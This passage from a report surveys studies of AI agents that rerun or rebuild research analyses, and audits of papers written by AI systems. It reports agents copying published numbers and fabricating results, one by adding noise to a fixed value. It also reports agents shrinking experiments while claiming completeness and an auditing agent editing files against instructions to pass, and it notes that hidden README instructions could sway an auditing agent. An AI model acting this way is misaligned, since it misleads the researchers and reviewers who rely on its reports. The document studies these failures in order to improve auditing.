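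The 37% comes from 2024 models, mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o, used in an awkward setup. ChatGPT could run Python, but the papers the teams worked on used Stata or R. When ChatGPT could not run an analysis, team members ran its code on their own computers. In later focus groups, participants described invented file paths and long rounds of debugging. The organizers consider the 37% a lower bound on what a well-designed autonomous system could do.

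### Coding agents and working packages

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can edit files, install software and debug programs without a person relaying messages. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested both on SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks based on 54 papers in political science, psychology, sociology and communication. A typical task is to report one coefficient from a particular table, to three decimal places.

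The researchers first ran each paper's code three times by hand, and kept only results that matched the published ones every time. They also removed titles, authors' names and saved results from the packages. Ten tasks needed data that the package did not contain, and the correct answer to these was "No Data".

Claude Code, using the model Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right on average over three runs. It got every task right for 78.0% of the papers, a lower rate because a single wrong answer fails the whole paper. With about four tasks per paper, mistakes spread at random would leave roughly 76% of papers fully correct (0.934⁴ ≈ 0.76).

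Codex, using GPT-5.3-Codex, succeeded on only 62.1% of the tasks and 35.8% of the papers, even though the researchers gave it extra instructions on repairing broken code. Much of the gap between it and Claude Code came from faults that also trouble human evaluators, such as missing R packages and file paths that worked only on the authors' computers. Claude Code dealt with these every time, while Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of the tasks.

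Agents have improved quickly. Alizadeh and colleagues note that in 2024 the best agent scored 19% on the hardest level of CORE-Bench, an earlier test that covers computer science, social science and medicine. A later agent reached 51.1%.

Memorization probably does not explain Claude Code's score on the new benchmark. Claude Code did about as well on papers published after its training data ended (96.2%) as on older ones (93.3%), and it could name the title, authors, journal and year of only 11.1% of the papers. But the score applies only to packages that people had already found to work, and many published packages lack data or code.

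### When the agent can read the published result

Alizadeh and colleagues repeated the test twice, first with the original paper added to each package, then with both the paper and a prompt that nudged the agents toward the published result. The table shows the effect on the ten tasks with missing data.

| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Package only | 100% | 100% |
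| Package and paper | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Package, paper and nudging prompt | 70.0% | 60.0% |

One of these tasks asks what share of American respondents cheated on a survey. The package contains the study's German data but not its American data, so nobody can calculate the answer. An agent that has only the package finds no American data and answers "No Data". If it also has the paper, it can copy a number from the text. Claude Code gave wrong answers in 11 of 30 attempts (ten tasks, three runs each), and Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to copying. The copied number may be the study's true result, but the agent has not checked it.

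Giving Claude Code the paper raised its accuracy from 93.4% to 94.5% across all 221 tasks, and from about 93% to 96% when the ten impossible tasks are excluded. The paper may have helped the agent work out which script to run. But the published number is always the right answer for the other 211 tasks, so a copied result scores the same as a successful rerun.

Even seeing a paper's title may help an agent score higher. Alizadeh and colleagues tested Claude Code and Codex on the 28 social science papers in CORE-Bench. Both agents scored 100% when the papers included their titles and authors' names. After the researchers removed the names, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%.

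The nudging prompt told the agents to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choose the results closest to the paper. If the code gives an effect of 0.12 with a p-value of .08, but the paper reports 0.18 with a p-value of .03, an auditor should report the difference. An agent with this prompt might instead do a specification search, changing the control variables or dropping some observations until it gets 0.18.

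Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the nudging prompt made both agents less reliable on the impossible tasks, but their figures show this only for Codex. Codex's correct answers fell from 27 of 30 with the paper alone to 18 when the nudge was added. Claude Code's rose from 19 to 21, so its loss of accuracy came entirely from having the paper. The test is also weak evidence about specification search, because the code for the other 211 tasks already gives the published result, so the agents had nothing to search for. On those tasks the nudge may even have helped Codex, which almost stopped giving up. Its accuracy on all tasks rose to 74.1%.

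The simplest protection against copying is to hide the results from the agent. In early tests for *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) found that agents often copied results they could access. They therefore gave agents blank tables to fill in, and scanned each run for forbidden files and for results that the agent had typed into its code instead of calculating.

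### Xu and Yang's workflow

Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, guard against invented numbers by restricting what the language model does. The model, Claude, reads error messages and decides which program to run next, but it does none of the statistical calculations. Fixed programs do those, so the same version of the workflow should give the same numbers for the same package every time. The workflow goes as follows:

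1. It reads the paper's PDF, finds the link to the replication package and downloads the package.
2. It prepares the code to run unattended, for example by correcting file paths.
3. It runs all the code and records the coefficients, standard errors and sample size of every regression.
4. A model that can read images extracts every coefficient from the regression tables in the paper.
5. A program rounds each calculated coefficient to the number of decimals in the paper and checks whether the two are equal. A calculated 0.2043 matches a printed 0.20 but not a printed 0.21.
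6. If too few coefficients match, the workflow tries up to three rounds of repairs and then gives its verdict.

If the workflow fails in a new way, a person reviews the failure and adds a rule to the next version. The matching program assigns calculated coefficients to table cells by finding the best overall pairing, but a package that runs hundreds of regressions could still produce a match for a number like 0.02 by chance.

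Xu and Yang demonstrate the workflow on a 2017 study of vote buying in Colombia. The workflow ran 25 Stata scripts and matched 31 of the paper's 35 coefficients in under four minutes. The other four needed survey data that the public package did not include. The verdict was "largely reproducible", even though every coefficient the workflow could test had matched.

Xu and Yang then applied it to 384 papers from three leading political science journals, eight from each journal for each year from 2010 to 2025. In 2015 and 2016 the journals adopted new data-sharing rules under the Data Access and Research Transparency (DA-RT) initiative. Xu and Yang report that 20.8% of papers were fully or largely reproducible before the rules and 82.5% after. The results changed between versions of the study, and these are from the June 2026 revision.

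Missing material caused most of the failures. The packages for 130 papers were not accessible. Of the 254 papers with accessible packages, 234 (92.1%) were fully or largely reproducible and 20 were not.

Xu and Yang credit the journals' rules, especially the requirement that someone verify each package before publication. The rules probably helped, since authors who must deposit a package usually do. But comparing earlier and later papers also captures any general trend toward openness, and code sharing rose just as steadily in machine learning, where the main conferences only encouraged it. In the March version of the study, the *American Journal of Political Science*, the first of the three journals to have outsiders verify packages, had the highest success rate after the change, but it was already well ahead before.

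### Agents as artifact reviewers

*Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* proposes that computer science conferences use agents in a similar way. An agent could take over the early "kick the tires" stage, for example, so that authors would learn about a missing file within hours and have more time to fix it.

An agent's skill at repairs could make badges less informative, though. The Functional badge describes the artifact, but an agent that installs missing software and rewrites file paths without reporting it could pass an artifact that most readers couldn't run. Reproducibility statistics have the same problem. In the March version of their study, Xu and Yang counted ten papers as fully reproducible after the workflow had repaired errors in the papers' code. A conference should therefore require the agent to list every repair, so that the committee can decide which ones the authors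 must make themselves.

Agents that can rerun social science packages may not do as well with computer systems research, which involves long experiments and unusual hardware. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* that authors might prepare their submissions to pass the automated check instead of improving the analysis. Because agents read everything in a package, an author could also hide instructions in a README that nudge the agent toward a favorable verdict.

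### Rebuilding an analysis without the code

An agent can also write its own code instead of rerunning the original. Kohler and colleagues tested this on 48 economics and political science papers that the Institute for Replication had found fully reproducible. For each paper, a language model wrote a description of the methods without any results. The agent received this description, the original data and the blank tables, and had to write Python programs to fill them in. None of the original code was in Python, so the agent could not simply repeat a program it had memorized.

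The most accurate combination was the model GPT-5.4 with OpenCode, an open-source coding tool. It got the sign right for 91% of the coefficients it produced, compared with 68% for always guessing positive. But it failed to produce about 14% of the coefficients, and counting those as wrong lowers its accuracy to about 78%.

More than 80% of the coefficients it did produce were within 1.96 standard errors of the published value. This standard is generous, since in the earlier survey example it would accept anything from about −0.04 to 0.44 as a match for 0.20.

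Vague descriptions in the papers seem to have caused many of the mismatches. For example, one paper did not explain how its data coded political parties. One agent assumed that 100 meant Democrats, while another correctly assumed 200 and got closer to the published table. Results also varied from run to run. When Kohler and colleagues had two of the agents repeat 20 papers, the same coefficient differed by more than 1.96 standard errors in 25% to 32% of comparisons between runs.

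Holtdirk and colleagues gave agents more freedom. In their main test, Claude Opus 4.7 received a paper, its data and a claim from the paper, but no code, and had to test the claim in one reasonable way. They ran this five times for each of 180 studies and got a usable estimate for 169. The majority verdict of the five runs agreed with the paper's conclusion for 80% of the 169, but the effect size matched closely for only 24%. A close match meant a difference of at most 0.05 in Cohen's d, which for two groups is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation. GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.1 did somewhat better, with close matches for 34% and 31%.

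A different estimate was not always a failure. For some studies the original data were unavailable, so the agent used data from a later replication, where the effect may really have been smaller.

Holtdirk and colleagues could compare the agent with human analysts on 82 of the studies. The agent reached the original paper's conclusion in 95% of them and the humans in 83%. This does not show that the agent was more accurate, as Holtdirk and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans had more freedom to choose their own analysis.

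The agent may also have leaned toward the answer it expected. Giving it only the abstract instead of the full paper reduced close matches only slightly, from 24% to 22%. But an abstract usually states the main finding, and the claim specified the direction of the effect, so the agent always knew which answer the paper supported. Still, the prompt's wording mattered little, as agreement with the papers' conclusions was 82% when the prompt asked for a supportive review and 77% when it asked for a skeptical one. Holtdirk and colleagues also looked through records of the agent's reasoning and found no sign of direct copying.

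### Cost per paper

The computing for a check now takes little money or time. Holtdirk and colleagues capped each run at $5, so five runs cost at most $25 per study. Xu and Yang's workflow took a median of under ten minutes for papers with a package to run, and about an hour for the most complex. Most of that time went to downloading packages and running the papers' code, which a human checker would also have to do.

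The American Economic Association's cost of about $750 per article is far higher than the figures for agents, but it also covers reports that help authors repair their packages. The figures for agents leave out the work of building and maintaining the system and investigating each mismatch. Cheaper runs may also be less accurate, since the best agent in Kohler and colleagues' test was the most expensive.

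A journal could use agents for a first pass and have people examine only the packages that fail. This would save the most labor where packages are complete. But nobody at the journal would open most of the packages, and a person who reruns a package sometimes notices a mistake in it.

### Finding errors in the code

Both SocSci-Repro-Bench and Xu and Yang's workflow count a rerun as successful if it matches the published number, so the survey analysis with duplicated rows would pass.

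An agent that rebuilds the analysis has a better chance of exposing this error. If it wrote its own merge and avoided the duplication, it would get a t-statistic of 1.67 instead of the published 2.36, and the journal would know to look for the cause. But a vague methods section or a mistake by the agent could also produce a mismatch, so someone would still have to compare the two programs. Kohler and colleagues chose papers whose results were already known to be reproducible, so their study does not show how often rebuilding the analysis would reveal a real error.

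A language model compared the agent's code with the authors' to explain the mismatches. People who audited a sample agreed that 49 of 53 differences between the programs were meaningful, but they confirmed the model's account of what caused them in only 33 of those 49 cases. The model was therefore good at pointing to the relevant code but less reliable at deciding whether the paper, the data or the agent was at fault.

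The 2024 trial reported in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* is the only one of these studies that measured how many errors people or AI found in authors' code. The average team missed about 85% of the known errors, which suggests that the task is hard for everyone. The share missed was about 15 percentage points higher for AI-led teams than for human-only teams, but there was no clear sign that AI-led teams raised more false alarms.

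Newer agents would probably find more, since they are much better at running and debugging code. But rerun rates cannot show how much more, because an agent can fix a file path without understanding the analysis. Researchers could test this directly by planting known errors in working packages, as Bianchi and colleagues did with the text of papers, and mixing in packages without planted errors. They could then count the errors an agent finds and the false alarms it raises.

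## What carries over to research produced by AI systems

People did the research in nearly all the cases described so far. The checks developed for it rest on the assumption that authors know what they did, can repair their packages and have a reputation to lose. AI scientist systems change most of these conditions, and some of the changes make auditing easier.

### How the starting conditions differ

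An AI agent works by issuing commands, so the software around it can record every command and its output. Few human researchers keep such complete records. But someone still has to organize the log. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, a report on four attempts at autonomous research, describes agents that lost track of earlier decisions and settings. The researchers had to instruct the coding agent to write down its decisions at the end of each session.

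Failed runs are also easier to keep, because they can stay in the log unless someone deletes them. An auditor can then check the log directly for specification search.

The volume of AI-generated papers is a problem because they are cheap to produce. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three coding agents wrote 117 computer science papers for about $9 each. Papers took 4 to 13 hours on average, depending on the agent.

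An editor can ask the AI system that wrote a paper about it, but without the original log, the system's answer may be a plausible guess. The system also has no career to protect. The person or company that submits the paper has a reputation to protect, but someone who submits hundreds of papers may not have read them all. These last points are inferences that none of the audits below tested.

The remaining difference is that developers can build a system to maximize a score, including the score that a reviewer will check.

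### Choosing experiments by their test scores

Machine learning researchers are supposed to use the test data only once, for the final evaluation. Picking the experiment with the best test score inflates the result, as does reporting the best of several random seeds. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined this problem in two open-source AI research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2.

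The researchers had each system choose from sets of five candidate experiments, ranked by their results on the training and validation data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate had the worst test score, and had the systems choose again. The AI Scientist v2 never picked the lowest-ranked candidate before the reversal, but picked it in 49% of 200 trials afterward. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

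In another experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, which should limit accuracy to about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracy of at least 97% in 4 of 20 runs. In those runs it used only part of the data or generated new data, and its papers did not always disclose this.

The researchers also tested what an auditor needs to see. They had a language model look for four kinds of flaw: poor choice of test datasets, data leakage, misuse of metrics, and selection by test score. For each kind, it judged 200 projects, half of them flawed. It was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

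Even with the logs, it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in five had a given flaw, about 60% of its flags would be false alarms. The researchers planted some of the flaws and edited the logs to match, so the test is weak evidence about flaws that leave no trace in a log.

### Numbers that the code does not support

In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues used a coding agent to extract and check 6,978 individual numerical results and figures from 144 AI-generated papers with code. The agent read the code and ran it where necessary. It verified 50.0% of the results, could not verify 28.8%, and classified 21.2% as fabricated, meaning that the paper conflicted with the code, the data or the output, whatever the reason.

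Some of the papers came from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference that required an AI system as the main author. The others came from three automated research systems.

| Source | Papers | Verified results | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Papers with any fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 30 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
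| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS | 30 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

The agent could check very little of the accepted conference papers, which is the main reason they look much better than the rejected ones. Of the results it could check, about 37% in accepted papers and 64% in rejected papers were fabricated. FARS, the newest system, had by far the lowest fabrication rate, so the figures for older systems may not describe current ones.

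One paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, which it defined as the share of trials that reached a goal. The evaluation script computed this rate by adding random noise to a fixed value of 0.85, without counting any trials. Anyone who reran the script would get a number close to the published one.

Six AI researchers reviewed the flags in 30 of the papers and confirmed 142 of 144, a precision of 98.6%. Chen and colleagues did not measure how many fabrications the agent missed, but they compared it with a second agent, Codex, which raised 337 flags on the same 30 papers. The reviewers confirmed 270 of them. If the two agents divided the papers into results in roughly the same way, the more precise agent found at most about half of the fabrications.

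The study has no human comparison group, and its category of fabrication is broad. About a quarter of the mismatches between the described experiments and the code were wrong formulas or metrics, which would count as coding errors in a human paper. So these rates do not show that AI systems are less reliable than people.

### Matching scores and mismatched methods

In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 60 papers from four existing AI systems and 15 from their own, all on five problems in computer systems research. Their standard, Chain-of-Evidence, requires every claim to trace back to a recorded source. They reran each solution to check the paper's score, except on one problem where scores depend on the hardware. They also searched databases for each reference and had language models compare the described method with the code.

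| System | Scores that matched | Methods that matched the code | References that do not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 0 of 159 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 | 3 of 196 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 42 of 201 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 | 21 of 222 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 | 0 of 337 |

A matching score proves little about whether a paper describes its method accurately. Nearly all of DeepScientist's scores matched, but two-thirds of its papers described a different method from the one in the code.

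In four papers by The AI Scientist v2, the reported score came from a different experiment than the submitted code. One paper reported 25.39, but its chosen solution scored 22.79. The auditors traced the higher number to a side experiment that tested the effect of one component.

Some failures had more to do with the audit than with the systems. Meng and colleagues had to adapt The AI Scientist v2 heavily to these problems, and they advise against comparing its method-to-code result with the other systems' results. Several AutoResearchClaw solutions failed because helper files were missing when the auditors reran them. ScientistOne's lead is also less convincing because the same team designed the system and the audit.

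### Experiments that shrink without notice

In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 30 runs in which an agent tried to reproduce published machine learning work. The agent had a written specification of the required data, components and comparisons. Although 93% of the runs executed robustly, only 13 of the 30 were free of unreported departures from the specification, which the researchers call methodological hallucinations.

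The most common fault, found in 16 runs, was stopping early while claiming to have tested everything. In one case, the agent evaluated only one of three required configurations. In 6 runs, the agent changed the experiment without reporting it, for example by training a model from scratch after a download failed. In 5 runs, it replaced a core part of the method. One study needed a model that generates text, and when that component failed, the agent substituted a program that looked up exact matches, yet the resulting numbers still agreed with the paper.

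The count of 13 comes from the researchers' own automated checks and excludes runs whose only fault was a nonstandard label in the output file. Yu and colleagues also had a published paper to compare each run with. An auditor of new research has no such reference, except perhaps the plan the system wrote before it started.

### Deposits, reruns and badges

Mandatory deposit carries over well to AI-generated papers, but the deposit should include logs of all runs as well as code and data. Luo and colleagues recommend this, and their detection results support it. Voluntary deposit was not enough at Agents4Science. The conference accepted 48 papers, according to *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, and Chen and colleagues found available code for only 27.

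An independent rerun is still useful, but passing one means less than it does for human research. The auditor has to look for coding errors and also confirm that the code contains a real experiment, as the invented 85.5% shows. The auditing tool presented in *Beyond the Text* (2026) therefore compares a paper's claims with its code before running the code.

An agent that does the rerun should not be able to change the files or see the published numbers, since it might copy them. In early tests reported in *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), the auditing agent sometimes edited source files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this.

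Badges need clearer criteria. *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* tested agents on 60 artifacts and compared their badge decisions with human ones. Replacing ACM's general descriptions with detailed criteria raised exact agreement by 11 to 28 percentage points. But detailed criteria also give an AI system a clearer target. Treude and colleagues want reviewers to focus on whether an artifact exposes the assumptions and connects the evidence to the claims, rather than on how polished it looks.

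### Author-chosen claims and cooperative repair

Conferences such as EuroSys let authors list the claims that evaluators will test. An audit of AI-generated research should not be limited to such a list, because the AI system could include only results that will pass. This is an inference, since none of these studies tested it. There is also less practical need for a list now. Human evaluators lack the time to test everything, but the agent used by Chen and colleagues examined an average of 48 results per paper.

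A list can still help an auditor find the right script. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) had authors state which figures and tables their code could reproduce and why others might fail. In a test on ten papers, the auditing agent asked for clarification or repairs on 58% of results with these statements and 72% without them. The statements may have prevented needless requests or led the agent to excuse real faults. Nobody independently established which requests were justified, so the study cannot show which happened.

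The same conference also shows that repair works well when authors can answer questions. The agent checked 133 figures and tables in 36 papers and, after human review, raised 20 issues. All 20 were closed after authors replied or revised their material, although some results remained unverified. One author answered a question within six hours, which let a reviewer run a demonstration and close the issue.

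Repairs by an AI system need stricter rules. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, agents often simplified the experiment when they met technical obstacles. When training took too long, one replaced a planner that searches through possible actions with a basic standard method. A system asked to fix a mismatch might do the same. Sensible precautions would be to keep the original package, rerun every result after a repair, and have a named person approve any change to the method. The evidence is indirect, because none of these audits tested an AI system's repairs to its own package.

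### Narrow checks and provenance records

Narrow automatic checks transfer most easily. A database search can establish that a reference does not exist, and Meng and colleagues found 66 such references among the 778 in papers from the four existing systems. AI systems will learn to pass these checks, but sometimes they will do so by improving the research. ScientistOne, for example, avoids invented references by taking them from a scholarly database.

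Checks work less well when a system can pass by changing only the text, as it could with statcheck. They also cover only what someone thought to include. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes an audit of a generated report's function names, parameters, citations, metrics and figures. The audit found no substantive mismatch, but the paper warns that this check does not replace an audit of the report's claims.

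Provenance records should work better for AI systems than for people, because software can write them during the research. ScientistOne attaches a log entry to each number in a draft, and an automatic check matched 627 of 639 numbers across 15 papers to their entries. Tracing the numbers did not prevent one of these papers from misdescribing its method. It reported an "LLM-guided evolutionary search", but its code followed fixed rules and never called a language model.

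*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) compared records from three systems by having agents audit 50 claims from each. The audits were more accurate with DiscoveryAgent's structured records than with the other systems' files. But each system's claims were different, so one system's claims may have been easier to judge than another's.

The system that did the research should not be able to alter the record of its work. This is an inference from the human cases, where investigators relied on files outside the suspect's control, and from the auditing agents that edited files against instructions. A separate service could store and sign the record, as in the TRACE project.

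### Expert reanalysis and its cost

Expert reanalysis also carries over, but there are too few experts to do it for every paper. Bai and colleagues tested how much of this work an AI agent could do, using 30 projects in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behavior. AI agents had done 20 of the projects and people had done 10. The auditing agent found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts had found, plus 51 that the experts had missed.

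In one project, an AI agent calculated a correlation of 0.66 from only the first 20 examples, without saying so. The auditing agent used the full dataset and got 0.72. No human expert had noticed this, but an expert did catch a figure that the report presented as an average over the whole test when it came from a single translation task.

Some of the 51 additional problems may be false alarms. The agent examined each project three times, and a problem counted if the agent reported it in any run. Only one expert, who was also an author of the study, reviewed each project.

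The experts spent an average of 2.2 hours on a project, far less than the 13 working days that teams in the *Nature* project spent on a paper, including robustness checks. The table applies these times to AI-generated research, assuming 10,000 papers a year, $100 an hour and an eight-hour day.

| Step | Cost per paper | Cost for 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write the paper | $9 | $90,000 |
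| Journal staff check the package, at the AEA's cost | $750 | $7.5 million |
| Agents rerun or rebuild the analysis, at the $25 cap for five runs in Holtdirk's study | $25 | $250,000 |
| An expert works through a checklist for 2.2 hours | $220 | $2.2 million |
| Experts reanalyze the study for 13 days | $10,400 | $104 million |

Reruns by agents would cost about a thirtieth as much as the AEA's checks, though experiments that need long training runs would cost more than $25. Full reanalysis would still cost over $100 million, more than 1,000 times as much as writing the papers, because someone has to decide whether the method suits the question and which alternative analyses are reasonable.

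Auditing systems instead of individual papers can save money, because the same software writes many papers and its faults can recur. AutoResearchClaw's three nonexistent references, for example, were all the same entry from a list built into the system. Zhang and colleagues also found large differences between coding agents. Papers conflicted with their own code or results in 5% of cases for Codex, 31% for Claude Code and 77% for Kimi Code.

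If 30% of a system's papers have such a conflict, a random sample of 20 will almost certainly include at least one (1 − 0.7²⁰ is over 99.9%). Reanalyzing 20 papers would cost about $208,000. If only 5% of papers have a conflict, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including one, and reaching 95% takes 59 papers. These calculations assume that the experts recognize every conflict. Auditors would also have to repeat the audit when the developer changes the model.

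### The argument from complete logs

The precedents from human research may be misleading because so many involve missing information. Baggerly and Coombes spent years reconstructing analyses that the Duke group had not documented. If an agent logs everything, an auditor can look up what it did and relies less on authors' explanations. The audits give this argument some support, since Meng and colleagues used stored results to trace the misreported score of 25.39 to a particular experiment. That would have been much harder with a typical artifact package from human research.

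But an auditor cannot tell from even a complete log whether the question was worth asking or whether the test could answer it. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Codex had the fewest conflicts between papers and records, yet 41% of its papers relied on experiments that were too limited, such as a test on one small dataset. Reviewers who could inspect the code and logs did not give Codex higher scores when it had faster hardware, which suggests that the experimental design was at fault.

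*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes an agent that tested its hypothesis even though its baseline performed 95% below established results, which made any comparison meaningless. Yu and colleagues describe runs in which the code worked but the experiment was too small to show the published method's advantage, so a simpler method performed better, contradicting the original paper. An auditor could confirm every number in such a log and still accept the wrong conclusion if they didn't check whether the experiment was large enough.
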